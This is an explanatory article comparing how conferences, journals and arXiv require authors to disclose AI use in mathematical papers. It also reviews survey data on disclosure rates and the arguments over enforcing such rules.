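**Reviewers' own AI use.** Committee members and outside reviewers may use language models to check correctness, search earlier work and understand technical points. The committee expects them to evaluate the paper themselves, and each review has a section where they describe any use of AI. Authors can then see whether a model helped produce an objection, which is useful because models often report errors that don't exist. Other venues are stricter. WG, a conference on graph theory in computer science, does not allow reviewers to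 upload papers to generative AI tools.

An author can request an exception to any of the rules by emailing the committee's chair with a justification.

### ACM stops asking about writing

ACM's rules matter well beyond its own conferences. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) examined the policies of 65 leading computer science conferences and found disclosure rules at 35. Of these, 29 borrowed closely from a professional society's policy, and 21 linked to, mentioned or quoted ACM's. None of the four societies in the study, which included ACM and the IEEE, gave specific guidance on what a disclosure statement should contain.

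ACM's older policy (2023) allowed authors to create content with generative AI but required them to disclose this fully, and advised them to disclose when in doubt. It exempted basic tools for spelling, grammar and translation.

ACM abandoned this approach in its 2026 update. SIGCSE TS, a conference on computing education, includes the new text in its *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*. Authors who use AI in research that bears directly on their conclusions must describe the specific uses in detail in the methods section. Authors who use it to help write the paper no longer have to disclose that use. All authors remain responsible for problems in the content, whatever their source. If ACM discovers such a problem before publication, it may reject the paper and impose further penalties. If it discovers one after publication, it may retract the paper.

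ACM's examples of research are mostly experimental, such as collecting data and running simulations. But a proof bears directly on a theorem, so an author who used a model to prove a lemma would have to describe this. Theory papers rarely have a methods section, so STOC's "AI methodology" paragraph would be a natural place for this description. STOC's rule is stricter about writing than ACM's general policy. If a model drafts a paper's introduction, STOC would expect a disclosure because this goes beyond copy-editing the authors' own text, while the general policy would not require one.

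Research and writing are also hard to separate in mathematics. When Danus wrote up facts that its verifier had accepted, the first draft of one paper garbled a key lemma. Turning a sketch into a full proof is a writing task, but it can change the mathematics or introduce an error. An author could sincerely regard a model's work on this task as writing help and not disclose it, although readers would want to know.

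The update also changed the requirements at the WG conference, which tells authors to follow ACM's policy and adds no disclosure rule of its own. A conference that quoted the 2023 text on its website may still require more than ACM does.

### arXiv and the journals

Most mathematicians encounter arXiv's rules before any journal's. UKSG, an association for people in scholarly communication, reproduces the policy that arXiv adopted after ChatGPT appeared. arXiv already required authors to report significant use of sophisticated tools, and it extended this requirement to programs that generate text. It said that readers need this information to evaluate the work. *Policies on Generative AI for Scholarly Writing*, a collection of such rules, also quotes arXiv as saying that authors should not list a language tool as an author, and that each author individually takes full responsibility for the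 contents, "irrespective of how the contents were generated". A manuscript without a human author, like those OpenAI released in October, has nobody who could accept this responsibility.

In May 2026, arXiv clarified that authors who fail to check a model's output face a one-year ban. Research Information reports that Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced the penalty on X. FlowingData (2026) quotes him as saying that the ban applies when there is "incontrovertible evidence" that authors did not check what a model generated, because then "we can't trust anything in the paper". Such evidence includes a chatbot's comments to its user, such as an offer to make changes. According to TechSpot, a single offence is enough, but moderators must first flag and verify the evidence, and authors can appeal.

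This penalty is for carelessness, not undisclosed AI use. An author who hides a model's contribution is unlikely to be penalized if they remove the chatbot's remarks. A wrong sign in a calculation would not be incontrovertible evidence either, since people make the same mistake. The ban may discourage people from posting text they have never read, but it offers little protection against subtle errors in proofs.

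Journals are moving towards compulsory statements too. De Bie (2026), a mathematician at Ghent University, reports in *On AI statements in mathematics papers* that Springer told an editorial board he serves on that it would require AI statements for all new submissions by the end of the year. He does not give the wording of the rule, so it is unclear whether authors who used no AI would have to say so, or how much detail Springer would want. His report is second-hand, and Springer has not confirmed it publicly.

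The evidence about SIAM, the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics, is also indirect. BioRender, which makes software for scientific figures, lists SIAM among the publishers that require disclosure of AI use. But its summary divides that use into text, images and data analysis, so it is unclear whether authors must disclose that a model proved a lemma.

De Bie also suggests that authors who used AI for mathematics name the models, identify the sections or theorems the models helped with, and explain whether each model was used to explore ideas, prove something or review a proof. He thinks authors should also disclose funding from AI companies and early access to those companies' models. FOCS's rule covers neither, although both could affect how readers interpret a paper that praises a particular system. The Leiden Declaration likewise recommends a separate section on AI and other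 mathematical software.

### Compulsory statements in machine learning

Two machine-learning conferences require a statement about AI use in every paper, which removes the ambiguity of a missing one. For 2027, AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, requires an "AI Use Statement" immediately before the references. Authors who used no generative AI must say so there. AISTATS rejects papers that lack the statement without reviewing them. It also asks about AI use in the submission form, so the organizers do not depend on a reviewer reading the statement.

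ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* lists the tasks for which authors should disclose AI use, rather than relying on a general word such as "substantive". Authors must disclose AI use if a model formulated mathematical claims, provided "critical ingredients" for proving them or helped to write proofs. ICLR recommends disclosure for many smaller tasks, such as formatting references and suggesting a title. Its example statement also lists the tasks with mandatory disclosure for which authors did not use AI, and describes how they checked the output.

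ICLR's list closely resembles one that Mohapatra and Pruthi used when they asked 109 computer scientists which of 21 research tasks called for disclosure of AI use. The survey had no task about proofs, so ICLR's items on mathematics are additions. Respondents thought disclosure more necessary when the AI did most of the work and the author supervised it loosely. ICLR's list does not make this distinction, so "assist in the writing of proofs" covers both a mathematician who dictates an argument to a model and one who accepts the model's argument unread. Readers could tell these cases apart only if the authors described their checks.

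### The rules side by side

| Venue | Trigger | Content | Place | Audience | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOC 2027 | "Substantive use" | How the authors used AI | In the paper, ideally in an "AI methodology" paragraph | Anyone | None in the committee's explanation |
| FOCS 2026 and ITCS 2027 | AI that "materially affect[s] substantive content" | The tool and the parts it affected | End of the paper | At least the reviewers | Case by case |
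| FORC 2027 | "Any substantial use" | No details specified | No place specified | At least the reviewers | None stated |
| ACM 2026 | Use in research, but not in writing | Specific uses, "in detail" | Methods section | Readers of the paper | Rejection or retraction for problematic content |
| arXiv | "Any significant use" | The tools used | In the paper | Anyone | One-year ban for unchecked output |
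| ICLR 2027 | A list of tasks | Tasks done with and without AI, and how the authors checked them | Separate section and submission form | Reviewers, later anyone | Possible rejection for falsehoods or plagiarism |
| AISTATS 2027 | Every submission | How the authors used AI, or that they did not | Before the references and in the submission form | At least the reviewers | Rejection if the statement is missing |

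As the last column shows, ACM, arXiv and ICLR attach their stated penalties mainly to bad content, such as a falsehood or an invented reference. An author who submits a correct proof and conceals that a model found it is unlikely to face those penalties. AISTATS does punish a missing statement, but this is easy to enforce only because anyone can see that the statement is missing. The same check would not catch a false claim to have used no AI.

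Because their triggers differ, the rules also treat the same behaviour differently. The next table applies four of the rules to some common uses of AI. Where a rule's wording is ambiguous, the entry follows the most natural reading.

| What the model did | FOCS and ITCS | FORC | ACM | ICLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved a lemma | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose |
| Checked a finished proof and found no error | Probably exempt | Disclose | Probably disclose | Not listed |
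| Found a relevant earlier paper | Unclear | Disclose | Unclear | Recommended |
| Drafted the introduction | Probably disclose | Disclose | Exempt | Recommended |
| Corrected the grammar | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Recommended |

All four rules cover a lemma that a model proved, which is the most important case for deciding who found a proof, but they disagree about nearly everything else. An author who does not yet know where a paper will appear would be wise to record all these uses and shorten the record later.

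### What FOCS is considering

FOCS has not settled its rules for 2027. *FOCS community survey*, by Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, asks theorists for their views, following a discussion at the conference's business meeting on 9 November 2026. Yuval Rabani chairs the 2027 programme committee, and the other two lead the steering committee. The survey is open until 4 January 2027 and is not binding. Respondents should not expect anonymity, so some may be reluctant to share unpopular opinions.

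Several questions are about adopting parts of the STOC package. Respondents can say whether they want a limit on submissions per person, public archiving of papers, or a video. Those who support a video can choose whether it should be visible to everyone or only to the committee, and whether it should be a minimal test or a polished presentation. Another question is how far FOCS should preserve anonymous reviewing. One possible answer is that protecting human authors' credit should take precedence, with anonymity kept wherever technology allows.

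The survey also includes the statement that "reviewers should not penalize a paper for AI use per se". If FOCS adopted this rule and reviewers followed it, authors would have less reason to hide their use of AI. Respondents can separately say whether an incomprehensible exposition is enough to reject a strong result. If FOCS made that a rule, authors would have a reason to rewrite a model's proof before submitting it.

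One question is whether FOCS needs a different bar for "human-only papers and AI-assisted papers". No question is directly about whether authors should disclose their use of AI, but a committee could not apply two bars without knowing which papers are AI-assisted.

### Feige's proposal for separate tracks

Uriel Feige, a theoretical computer scientist at the Weizmann Institute, had already worked out a version of this idea. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, proposes sorting papers by the role AI played in them and accepting the best papers in each track. He does not want to tell researchers which tools to use. He does want to keep a community of human experts who can reason about mathematics on their own. He distinguishes four classes of paper, though a conference could combine some of them:

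- **No AI.** The authors declare that they used no AI tools. Feige has in mind researchers without access to good tools, students whose training excludes them, and people who simply prefer to work this way.
- **AI acknowledged.** Every author declares that a person who had contributed what the AI did would not have earned co-authorship, and that the author contributed more than all the AI tools combined.
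- **AI as a coauthor.** The AI's contribution would have earned a person co-authorship. The authors name the tools and declare that each of them also contributed significantly.
- **AI as the main contributor.** A person in the AI's place would have been the leading author. The authors name the tools and declare that they understand the paper well enough to present it and answer questions.

Feige's classes have an advantage over a word like "substantive" because researchers already have to decide who deserves to be a coauthor. But their standards differ. One person might make a coauthor of a colleague who suggested a single decisive construction, while another would thank that colleague in the acknowledgements. The second class also requires each author to compare their own contribution with the AI's, and theorists rarely have to rank contributions because they list authors alphabetically.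 If one of four authors did less than the model, the paper would have to move to another class, even if the other three had done nearly all the work.

Under Feige's system, an author's declaration would also decide whom they compete with, which an ordinary disclosure rule does not do. An author might therefore understate the AI's role to enter a weaker field. Feige prefers named submissions so that authors are accountable for their declarations, but names do not make a false declaration easier to detect. The incentive to understate AI use would depend largely on how many papers each track accepted, and Feige leaves such details open.

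He links the rules for reviewers to the same classes. Reviewers could always use AI on papers in the last class, but could use it on papers in the first only if the paper was already public or the authors agreed. Each conference would decide about the classes in between. Reviewers would use AI only for factual matters such as correctness and related work. They could not ask a model to improve on a paper's results unless the paper was public, because that would let them benefit from an idea before its author had published it. STOC 2027 posts every submission, so neither of the restrictions on non-public papers would apply there.

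Some machine-written proofs would not fit any of the four classes. The student who can vouch for a Lean proof but cannot explain the argument would not meet the condition for the last class, and neither would a company that submitted a proof nobody had understood. Feige's system would let a machine do most of the mathematics, but somebody would still have to learn the proof before submitting it.

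## Disclosure in practice, and the arguments over it

Feige's tracks would depend on what authors declare about their use of AI. In September 2026, more than half of the new papers in two fields of mathematics contained no declaration.

### One week of papers in two fields

De Bie looked for AI statements in the papers that arXiv listed from 14 to 18 September. He chose classical analysis and representation theory, which he follows for his own research, and included papers cross-listed from other fields. He opened all 152 papers himself and sorted them into four groups.

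| What the paper contains | Classical analysis | Representation theory | Both | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI statement | 42 | 43 | 85 | 55.9% |
| A statement that the authors used no AI | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3.9% |
| AI use only for language, typesetting or figures | 4 | 4 | 8 | 5.3% |
| AI use for the mathematics | 28 | 25 | 53 | 34.9% |

The 85 papers without a statement may or may not have involved AI, so the share of all the papers that used it for mathematics could be anywhere from 35%, if none of these 85 did, to 91%, if all of them did. Of the 67 papers with a statement, 79% report using AI for mathematics, but this rate probably doesn't apply to the others, because authors who used AI have more reason to write a statement.

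The papers from one week in two fields show that mathematicians were using AI in ordinary research as well as on famous problems. The results were almost the same in both fields. If these papers were a random sample, the margin of error would put the share reporting mathematical use between about 28% and 43%. A single week cannot show a trend, however, and other fields may differ.

### A count of 32,944 papers

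For *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) collected every paper submitted to arXiv's mathematics categories from 1 March to 20 August 2026 and used GPT-5.6 Terra to look for disclosures of AI use. The model had to quote a passage from the paper as evidence for each answer.

Disclosures appeared in 3,575 of the 32,944 papers (10.9%). In 1,712 papers (5.2%), authors reported substantive use, a category that in the study includes constructing proofs, formulating problems, and formalizing or verifying results. The most common single use was language and formatting, reported in 2,108 papers, and 1,225 papers reported help with a proof.

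| Month in 2026 | Any disclosed use | Substantive use |
|---|---|---|
| March | 4.7% | 1.4% |
| April | 5.5% | 2.2% |
| May | 7.8% | 3.1% |
| June | 9.3% | 4.1% |
| July | 14.9% | 7.3% |
| August (to the 20th) | 24.1% | 14.1% |

Substantive use grew tenfold by this measure, but some of the growth may come from authors becoming more willing to report it. The Leiden Declaration, which recommends disclosure, appeared in June. Authors reported substantive use in 13.1% of papers in metric geometry and 11.7% in combinatorics, but only 1.9% in numerical analysis. Jin and colleagues point out that habits of disclosure may explain part of these differences between fields.

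In De Bie's two fields, they found substantive use in 78 of 1,175 papers, or 6.6%, compared with his 35%. Most of the difference could be due to timing. Across mathematics, the August rate was 2.7 times the average for the whole period. The same ratio would put the two fields at about 18% in August. The overall rate had nearly doubled from July to August, and another doubling by mid-September would bring the two fields to about 36%. The close match with De Bie's figure is partly luck, since he also included cross-listed papers and used his own definition of mathematical use.

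Volunteers were still checking a sample of the model's answers by hand when the study appeared, so the model's error rate is unknown. At least one automatic measurement is clearly wrong, because the paper reports that articles average 1.93 pages but about 106,000 characters. This error does not directly affect the disclosure counts, but it is a reason to wait for the manual check before relying on small differences between fields.

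### How little a missing statement can reveal

*More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) compares declarations of AI use with an estimate based on changes in vocabulary, since some words became much more common once language models were available. It estimates that 54% of papers in 2025, give or take eight percentage points, were written with a language model's help. Only 0.81% declared it, or about one in 66 of the papers with signs of AI use. A check of 150 papers without a detected declaration found no declarations that the search had missed.

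The vocabulary method mainly detects language editing, which many venues don't require authors to disclose, so the missing declarations are not necessarily violations. Mathematicians evidently declare AI use more often than astronomers did in 2025. But in astronomy, a missing statement was almost no evidence that the authors had avoided AI.

The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use* (2026) describes a similar gap across all research. In one survey, 62% of researchers said they had used AI at some point in their research or publishing, while a check of 200 random articles found two declarations of AI use. These numbers are harder to compare, because a researcher who has used AI at some point may not have used it for every paper.

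Explicit rules seem to increase disclosure, though not enough. Mohapatra and Pruthi found disclosures in 64% of submissions to ICLR 2026 and in 40% of the papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. Many statements were not very informative. Authors most often reported polishing text and editing code, which the computer scientists in the survey considered less important to disclose than help with research design. Respondents also expected authors to take responsibility for AI-assisted work, but authors did not do so in 77% of the ICLR statements and 98% of the EMNLP ones.

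### Vague and informative statements

An author can comply with many disclosure rules by writing a sentence like this one:

> We used AI tools in the preparation of this paper.

A reader learns almost nothing from it. The authors may have corrected some commas, or a model may have written every proof. A made-up statement for the same paper could be much more useful:

> GPT-6 Astra proved Lemma 3.2. We gave it the statement and suggested induction on the rank. Its first proof tacitly assumed that the group was finite. The second author noticed this, and the model then found the argument printed here. Both authors checked that argument line by line. We used no AI for the other proofs.

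A referee can tell from this version which lemma to examine and which hidden assumption to watch for. It also shows that people supplied the method and found the mistake, which matters for credit, and it separates the model's work from the authors' checks. A phrase such as "AI-assisted proofreading" would blur this distinction because proofreading, as De Bie notes, can mean checking either the language or the mathematics.

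Even a short statement can be specific. For his essay on disclosure, Kretschmer reports using GPT-5.6 Sol to find historical examples and legal precedents, recall words when he knew only their definitions, and help with the bibliography. He wrote all the text himself. A reader checking the essay for AI errors would know to start with the examples and references. By contrast, the AI statement in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* names ChatGPT and Codex without versions, and readers have to go to the methods section to learn that GPT-5.6 Terra classified all the papers.

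Software can make detailed statements easier to write. Maximilian Kaipel's *mathAIdisclose*, available on CTAN, is a package for LaTeX, the typesetting system most mathematicians use. It lets authors attach a disclosure to a numbered lemma, theorem or definition, then prints each disclosure as a footnote or collects them all at the end. The footnotes would be particularly useful at theory conferences, where reviewers may not read to the end.

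Huiberts, in *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities*, argues that naming the model and the lemmas is not enough, because this assigns credit without describing a method. Mathematicians didn't need methods sections while they all worked in much the same way, by reading, discussing problems at a whiteboard and thinking. Now that their methods differ, she wants a full methods section, which could easily fill a page. She compares a language model to a telescope, which astronomers have to understand to learn about planets.

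The comparison is useful but limited, because a faulty telescope can lead an astronomer to a false conclusion, while a valid proof stays valid even if an unreliable model produced it. A page on methods therefore helps readers more in learning how to use models than in deciding whether a particular theorem is true.

What a disclosure should include depends on the project. For information theory, the mathematical study of communication, *From Formulation to Articulation* (Tian and Narayanan, 2026) proposes describing AI's role in four stages: formulating the problem, finding the solution, verifying it, and explaining it to people. It also asks authors to report checks of the reasoning separately from checks of numerical computations. This would prevent the common mistake of assuming that a proof is correct because its computer calculations have guaranteed error bounds, when the argument connecting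 those calculations to the theorem may still be wrong.

Some authors want statements to also cover the resources behind a paper. In Proofs and Prompts' *What AI can do for math* (2026), the mathematician Alice Barbora Tumpach adds a "resources disclosure" to her AI statement, where she reports her employment situation and her lack of access to a professional AI account. The Leiden Declaration recommends a section called "Tool and computational resource disclosure". This information would help a hiring committee compare a candidate who had unlimited access to the best models with one who had none, though some authors may not want to publish details about their jobs.

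### A record of who decided what

An author who writes a statement on AI use after months of work may no longer remember who suggested what. Eigner and colleagues propose preparing a "dialog report" from the researchers' saved conversation with the AI.

1. The researchers decide who the report is for and how much private material it may contain.
2. They number the turns in the conversation that have real content, and quote the human ones word for word.
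3. They count corrections, meaning turns that changed the next technical step, the scope of the work, or the conditions for accepting a result. They count the person's corrections of the AI separately from the AI's corrections of the person.
4. They pick out the turns that changed the direction of the research and list what the person and the AI each contributed there.

An example from the same paper shows what such a record could capture. One claim was that the largest value of x · e⁻ˣ for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The maximum is 1/e, about 0.3679, at x = 1, so the claim is false if 0.37 is exact but true if it is rounded to two decimals. The system tested both readings and left a person to choose between them. The dialog report would record that the AI proposed the claim, that a person accepted it, and that a person chose the reading. A brief AI statement would probably leave all this out.

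Eigner and colleagues refuse to calculate an overall "AI share" because they see no common scale for comparing one conceptual correction with thousands of lines of generated code. If they are right, Feige's second track would be hard to apply, since it requires each author to declare that they contributed more than all the AI tools combined.

They did not produce a dialog report for their example, so it is not known how much work one takes or how useful it is to readers. A dialog report would also be poorly suited to a run like the one in which Pharos worked for almost twenty hours without human guidance. It would correctly show zero human corrections, but readers would learn more from the routes the agents tried. Researchers may also leave out private ideas, so outsiders cannot use the report to settle every dispute about credit.

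### Authors who will not name the model

Some of the authors who replied to De Bie refused to say which model they had used. One referred him to a long preprint footnote explaining the refusal. Other papers omit the model's name. Jin and colleagues list the 50 oldest open problems that authors reported solving with substantive help from AI, and for two of them the paper does not specify a model.

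The argument for leaving out the model's name is reasonable. Guo thinks a public disclosure should normally describe what a tool did and not advertise a product. Mathematicians do not usually name the company that made their computer, and an AI company can use a list of theorems proved with its model to market it.

However, the AI system's name can affect how a reader interprets a check. On MathErrataBench, for example, GPT-6 Astra found far more of the known issues than any other model, so "an AI system found no errors" is less informative than a statement that names the system. The name also helps later readers judge whether a model could have seen an earlier proof in training. A brand name such as "ChatGPT" is not enough, because it covers many models with different abilities and training data.

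An author who objects to giving an AI company free advertising could keep the product name out of the abstract and put the exact version and date in a footnote. This gives the company less publicity without withholding anything from readers. An author who objects to mentioning the company anywhere in the paper could still give the details to the editor.

### Should disclosure be compulsory?

Kretschmer wants journals and conferences to urgently adopt requirements for detailed disclosure. His principle is that openness in scientific writing is always responsible, and that authors in doubt should give too much detail rather than too little. He also thinks mathematicians are poorly prepared for the ethical questions that AI raises. Proofs protected them from the reproducibility crisis in psychology and medicine, so they never had to require training in research ethics.

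A more practical reason for disclosure is that it helps readers decide what to check. The Leiden Declaration lists disclosure among the ways to make a reviewer's work easier.

Suppose a paper has ten lemmas of equal length, two proved by a model and eight by the author. If each of the model's proofs has a 10% chance of being wrong and each of the author's a 1% chance, the expected number of wrong proofs is 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28. A referee with time to check two lemmas would cover 71% of the expected errors by choosing the model's, compared with 20% by choosing at random.

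One objection to disclosure is that a proof is correct or incorrect regardless of who wrote it. Guo accordingly wants to judge correctness by the same standard with or without AI. But referees can apply the same standard to every lemma and still choose which ones to check first, just as they already read a newcomer more closely than an established author.

The error rates in the example are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. If models turned out to be more reliable than people, disclosure would still help, because the referee could then concentrate on the author's lemmas. Disclosure helps much less if the paper comes with a Lean proof and somebody has confirmed that the Lean statement matches the paper's theorem. The origin of the argument then hardly matters to a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

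Disclosure may also protect trust between mathematicians. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) describes hiding AI use to escape criticism from peers as "the scenario to be avoided at all costs". If readers often discovered such use after publication, they might begin to suspect everyone, including people who had worked without AI.

But disclosure may put honest authors at a disadvantage. *The Disclosure Tax* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2026) describes mathematicians who use AI daily and recommend it to colleagues, yet hesitate to mention it in a paper because they might be judged for it. *AI Disclosure Without Protection* cites a survey in which 17% of mid-career researchers admitted having AI write part of a paper without reporting it. In the same survey, 47% were willing to do this.

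Evidence about how readers react to disclosure is mixed. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026), studies show that disclosing the use of generative AI can reduce trust in a work. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite an experiment in which readers gave the highest marks for clarity to abstracts that people had written and a model had edited, and the lowest marks for quality and trust to abstracts written entirely by a model. Without a disclosure, readers speculated about where the text came from. These experiments tested reactions to prose, and readers might react differently to a model's proof.

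Requiring a disclosure statement in every paper, including papers whose authors used no AI, can reduce the penalty for disclosing, because the mere presence of a statement no longer attracts attention. This supports De Bie's advice to report non-use explicitly. Reviewers may still hold the content of a statement against an author, so venues would also have to tell them how to use it. *AI Disclosure Without Protection* argues that reviewers currently get no such guidance, and that better forms won't help while reviewers penalize authors who fill them in honestly.

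This makes the argument from trust harder to combine with the argument from checking. Referees can use a disclosure only by treating the disclosed parts differently. A workable instruction would be to check a model's lemma more closely but never to lower a paper's score because a model proved it. Referees may find the rule about scores hard to obey when they also have to judge how impressive a paper is.

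The remaining argument for disclosure is that it records how mathematicians work. Huiberts wants such a record so that people can learn from one another's methods. But AI use may soon be so common that disclosing it is pointless, a possibility that members of ACM's Publications Board have discussed. According to a message in *AI-generated conference submissions*, a discussion on a mailing list for programming-language researchers, AI use was becoming ubiquitous across ACM's publications, most of it went undisclosed, and people disagreed about whether there was still any point in requiring disclosure. ACM has since stopped requiring authors to disclose AI help with writing.

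The objection is convincing for a yes-or-no question, since the answer is useless if every author says yes. But detailed statements would still be informative if everyone used AI, because one author might ask a model to check references while another lets it find the whole proof. Nearly all biologists use laboratory equipment, and they still describe what they did with it. As far as the disclosures show, AI use in mathematics is not yet universal. The share was 24% in August 2026, but a rule written for that share may have to cover a much higher one within a year.

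### Enforcing a rule that authors can break unseen

The most serious objection to requiring disclosure is that authors can ignore the rule without being caught. Kretschmer saw this on the SODA 2027 committee. The conference had such a rule, but he calls it "effectively useless" because it was vague and had many loopholes. Authors who broke it took up a lot of reviewers' time and rarely faced discipline. Of those who tried to follow it, only a few gave enough detail to be helpful.

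A list of tasks like ICLR's would make the rule less vague, and a required format would lead to more detail. Neither would expose an author who lies. In the case where authors had never read their own submission, the committee learned this from their reply to the reviews, not from the paper.

Detection software is a poor substitute for such an admission. The same message in *AI-generated conference submissions* warns that detectors are more likely to raise false alarms about people who are not native speakers of English. Another message there reports that ACM was evaluating tools to detect AI use and others to find invented references. The tools for finding invented references are much easier to defend, because an editor can confirm that a reference does not exist but has no comparable way to check a detector's score. That score also depends on the wording, so an author who rewrote a model's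 proof by hand would probably pass.

Enforcing a stricter rule takes even more evidence. For 2026, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS required papers in its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, to be substantially human-written. Authors could use AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes, according to *ACM New AI Policy Discussed* (2026). No one can prove from a finished text who wrote it, so enforcing such a rule fairly means looking at how the paper was made, for example through dated drafts or saved prompts. Honest authors may not have kept these records, so missing records should not count as proof of a violation. Dishonest authors could also fabricate them.

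Penalties also have to fit the offence. In *AI-generated conference submissions*, a contributor familiar with ACM's procedures describes how ACM applied its older policy. A student who used AI harmlessly and did not know about the rule might get only a warning, plus a published correction if the paper had already appeared. If the AI use damaged the integrity of the paper, ACM would reject or retract it. Authors are more likely to correct an honest omission if the penalty is mild than if it is an automatic ban.

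A disclosure rule can be useful even if some authors lie. Journals also ask about conflicts of interest, though they can't verify every answer. Asking directly whether a language model was used removes the excuse of having misunderstood the rule. It also means that authors who hide their use of one must make a false statement, which an editor can act on if the truth comes out. But the question does little to stop people who submit machine-written papers under names whose reputation they don't care about. Limiting submissions and asking authors about their proofs are likely to work better against them.

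Many authors may need only a reminder to include an AI statement. De Bie sent emails about all 152 papers in his count, thanking authors who had included a statement and asking the others to add one. By the time he published his results, he had received 33 replies, and several authors had promised to add a statement in their next revision. An arXiv editor also promised to look further into AI statements. De Bie had planned to continue for two weeks but stopped after one because the work took so long. A required question on arXiv's submission form would reach every author without anyone having to email them.
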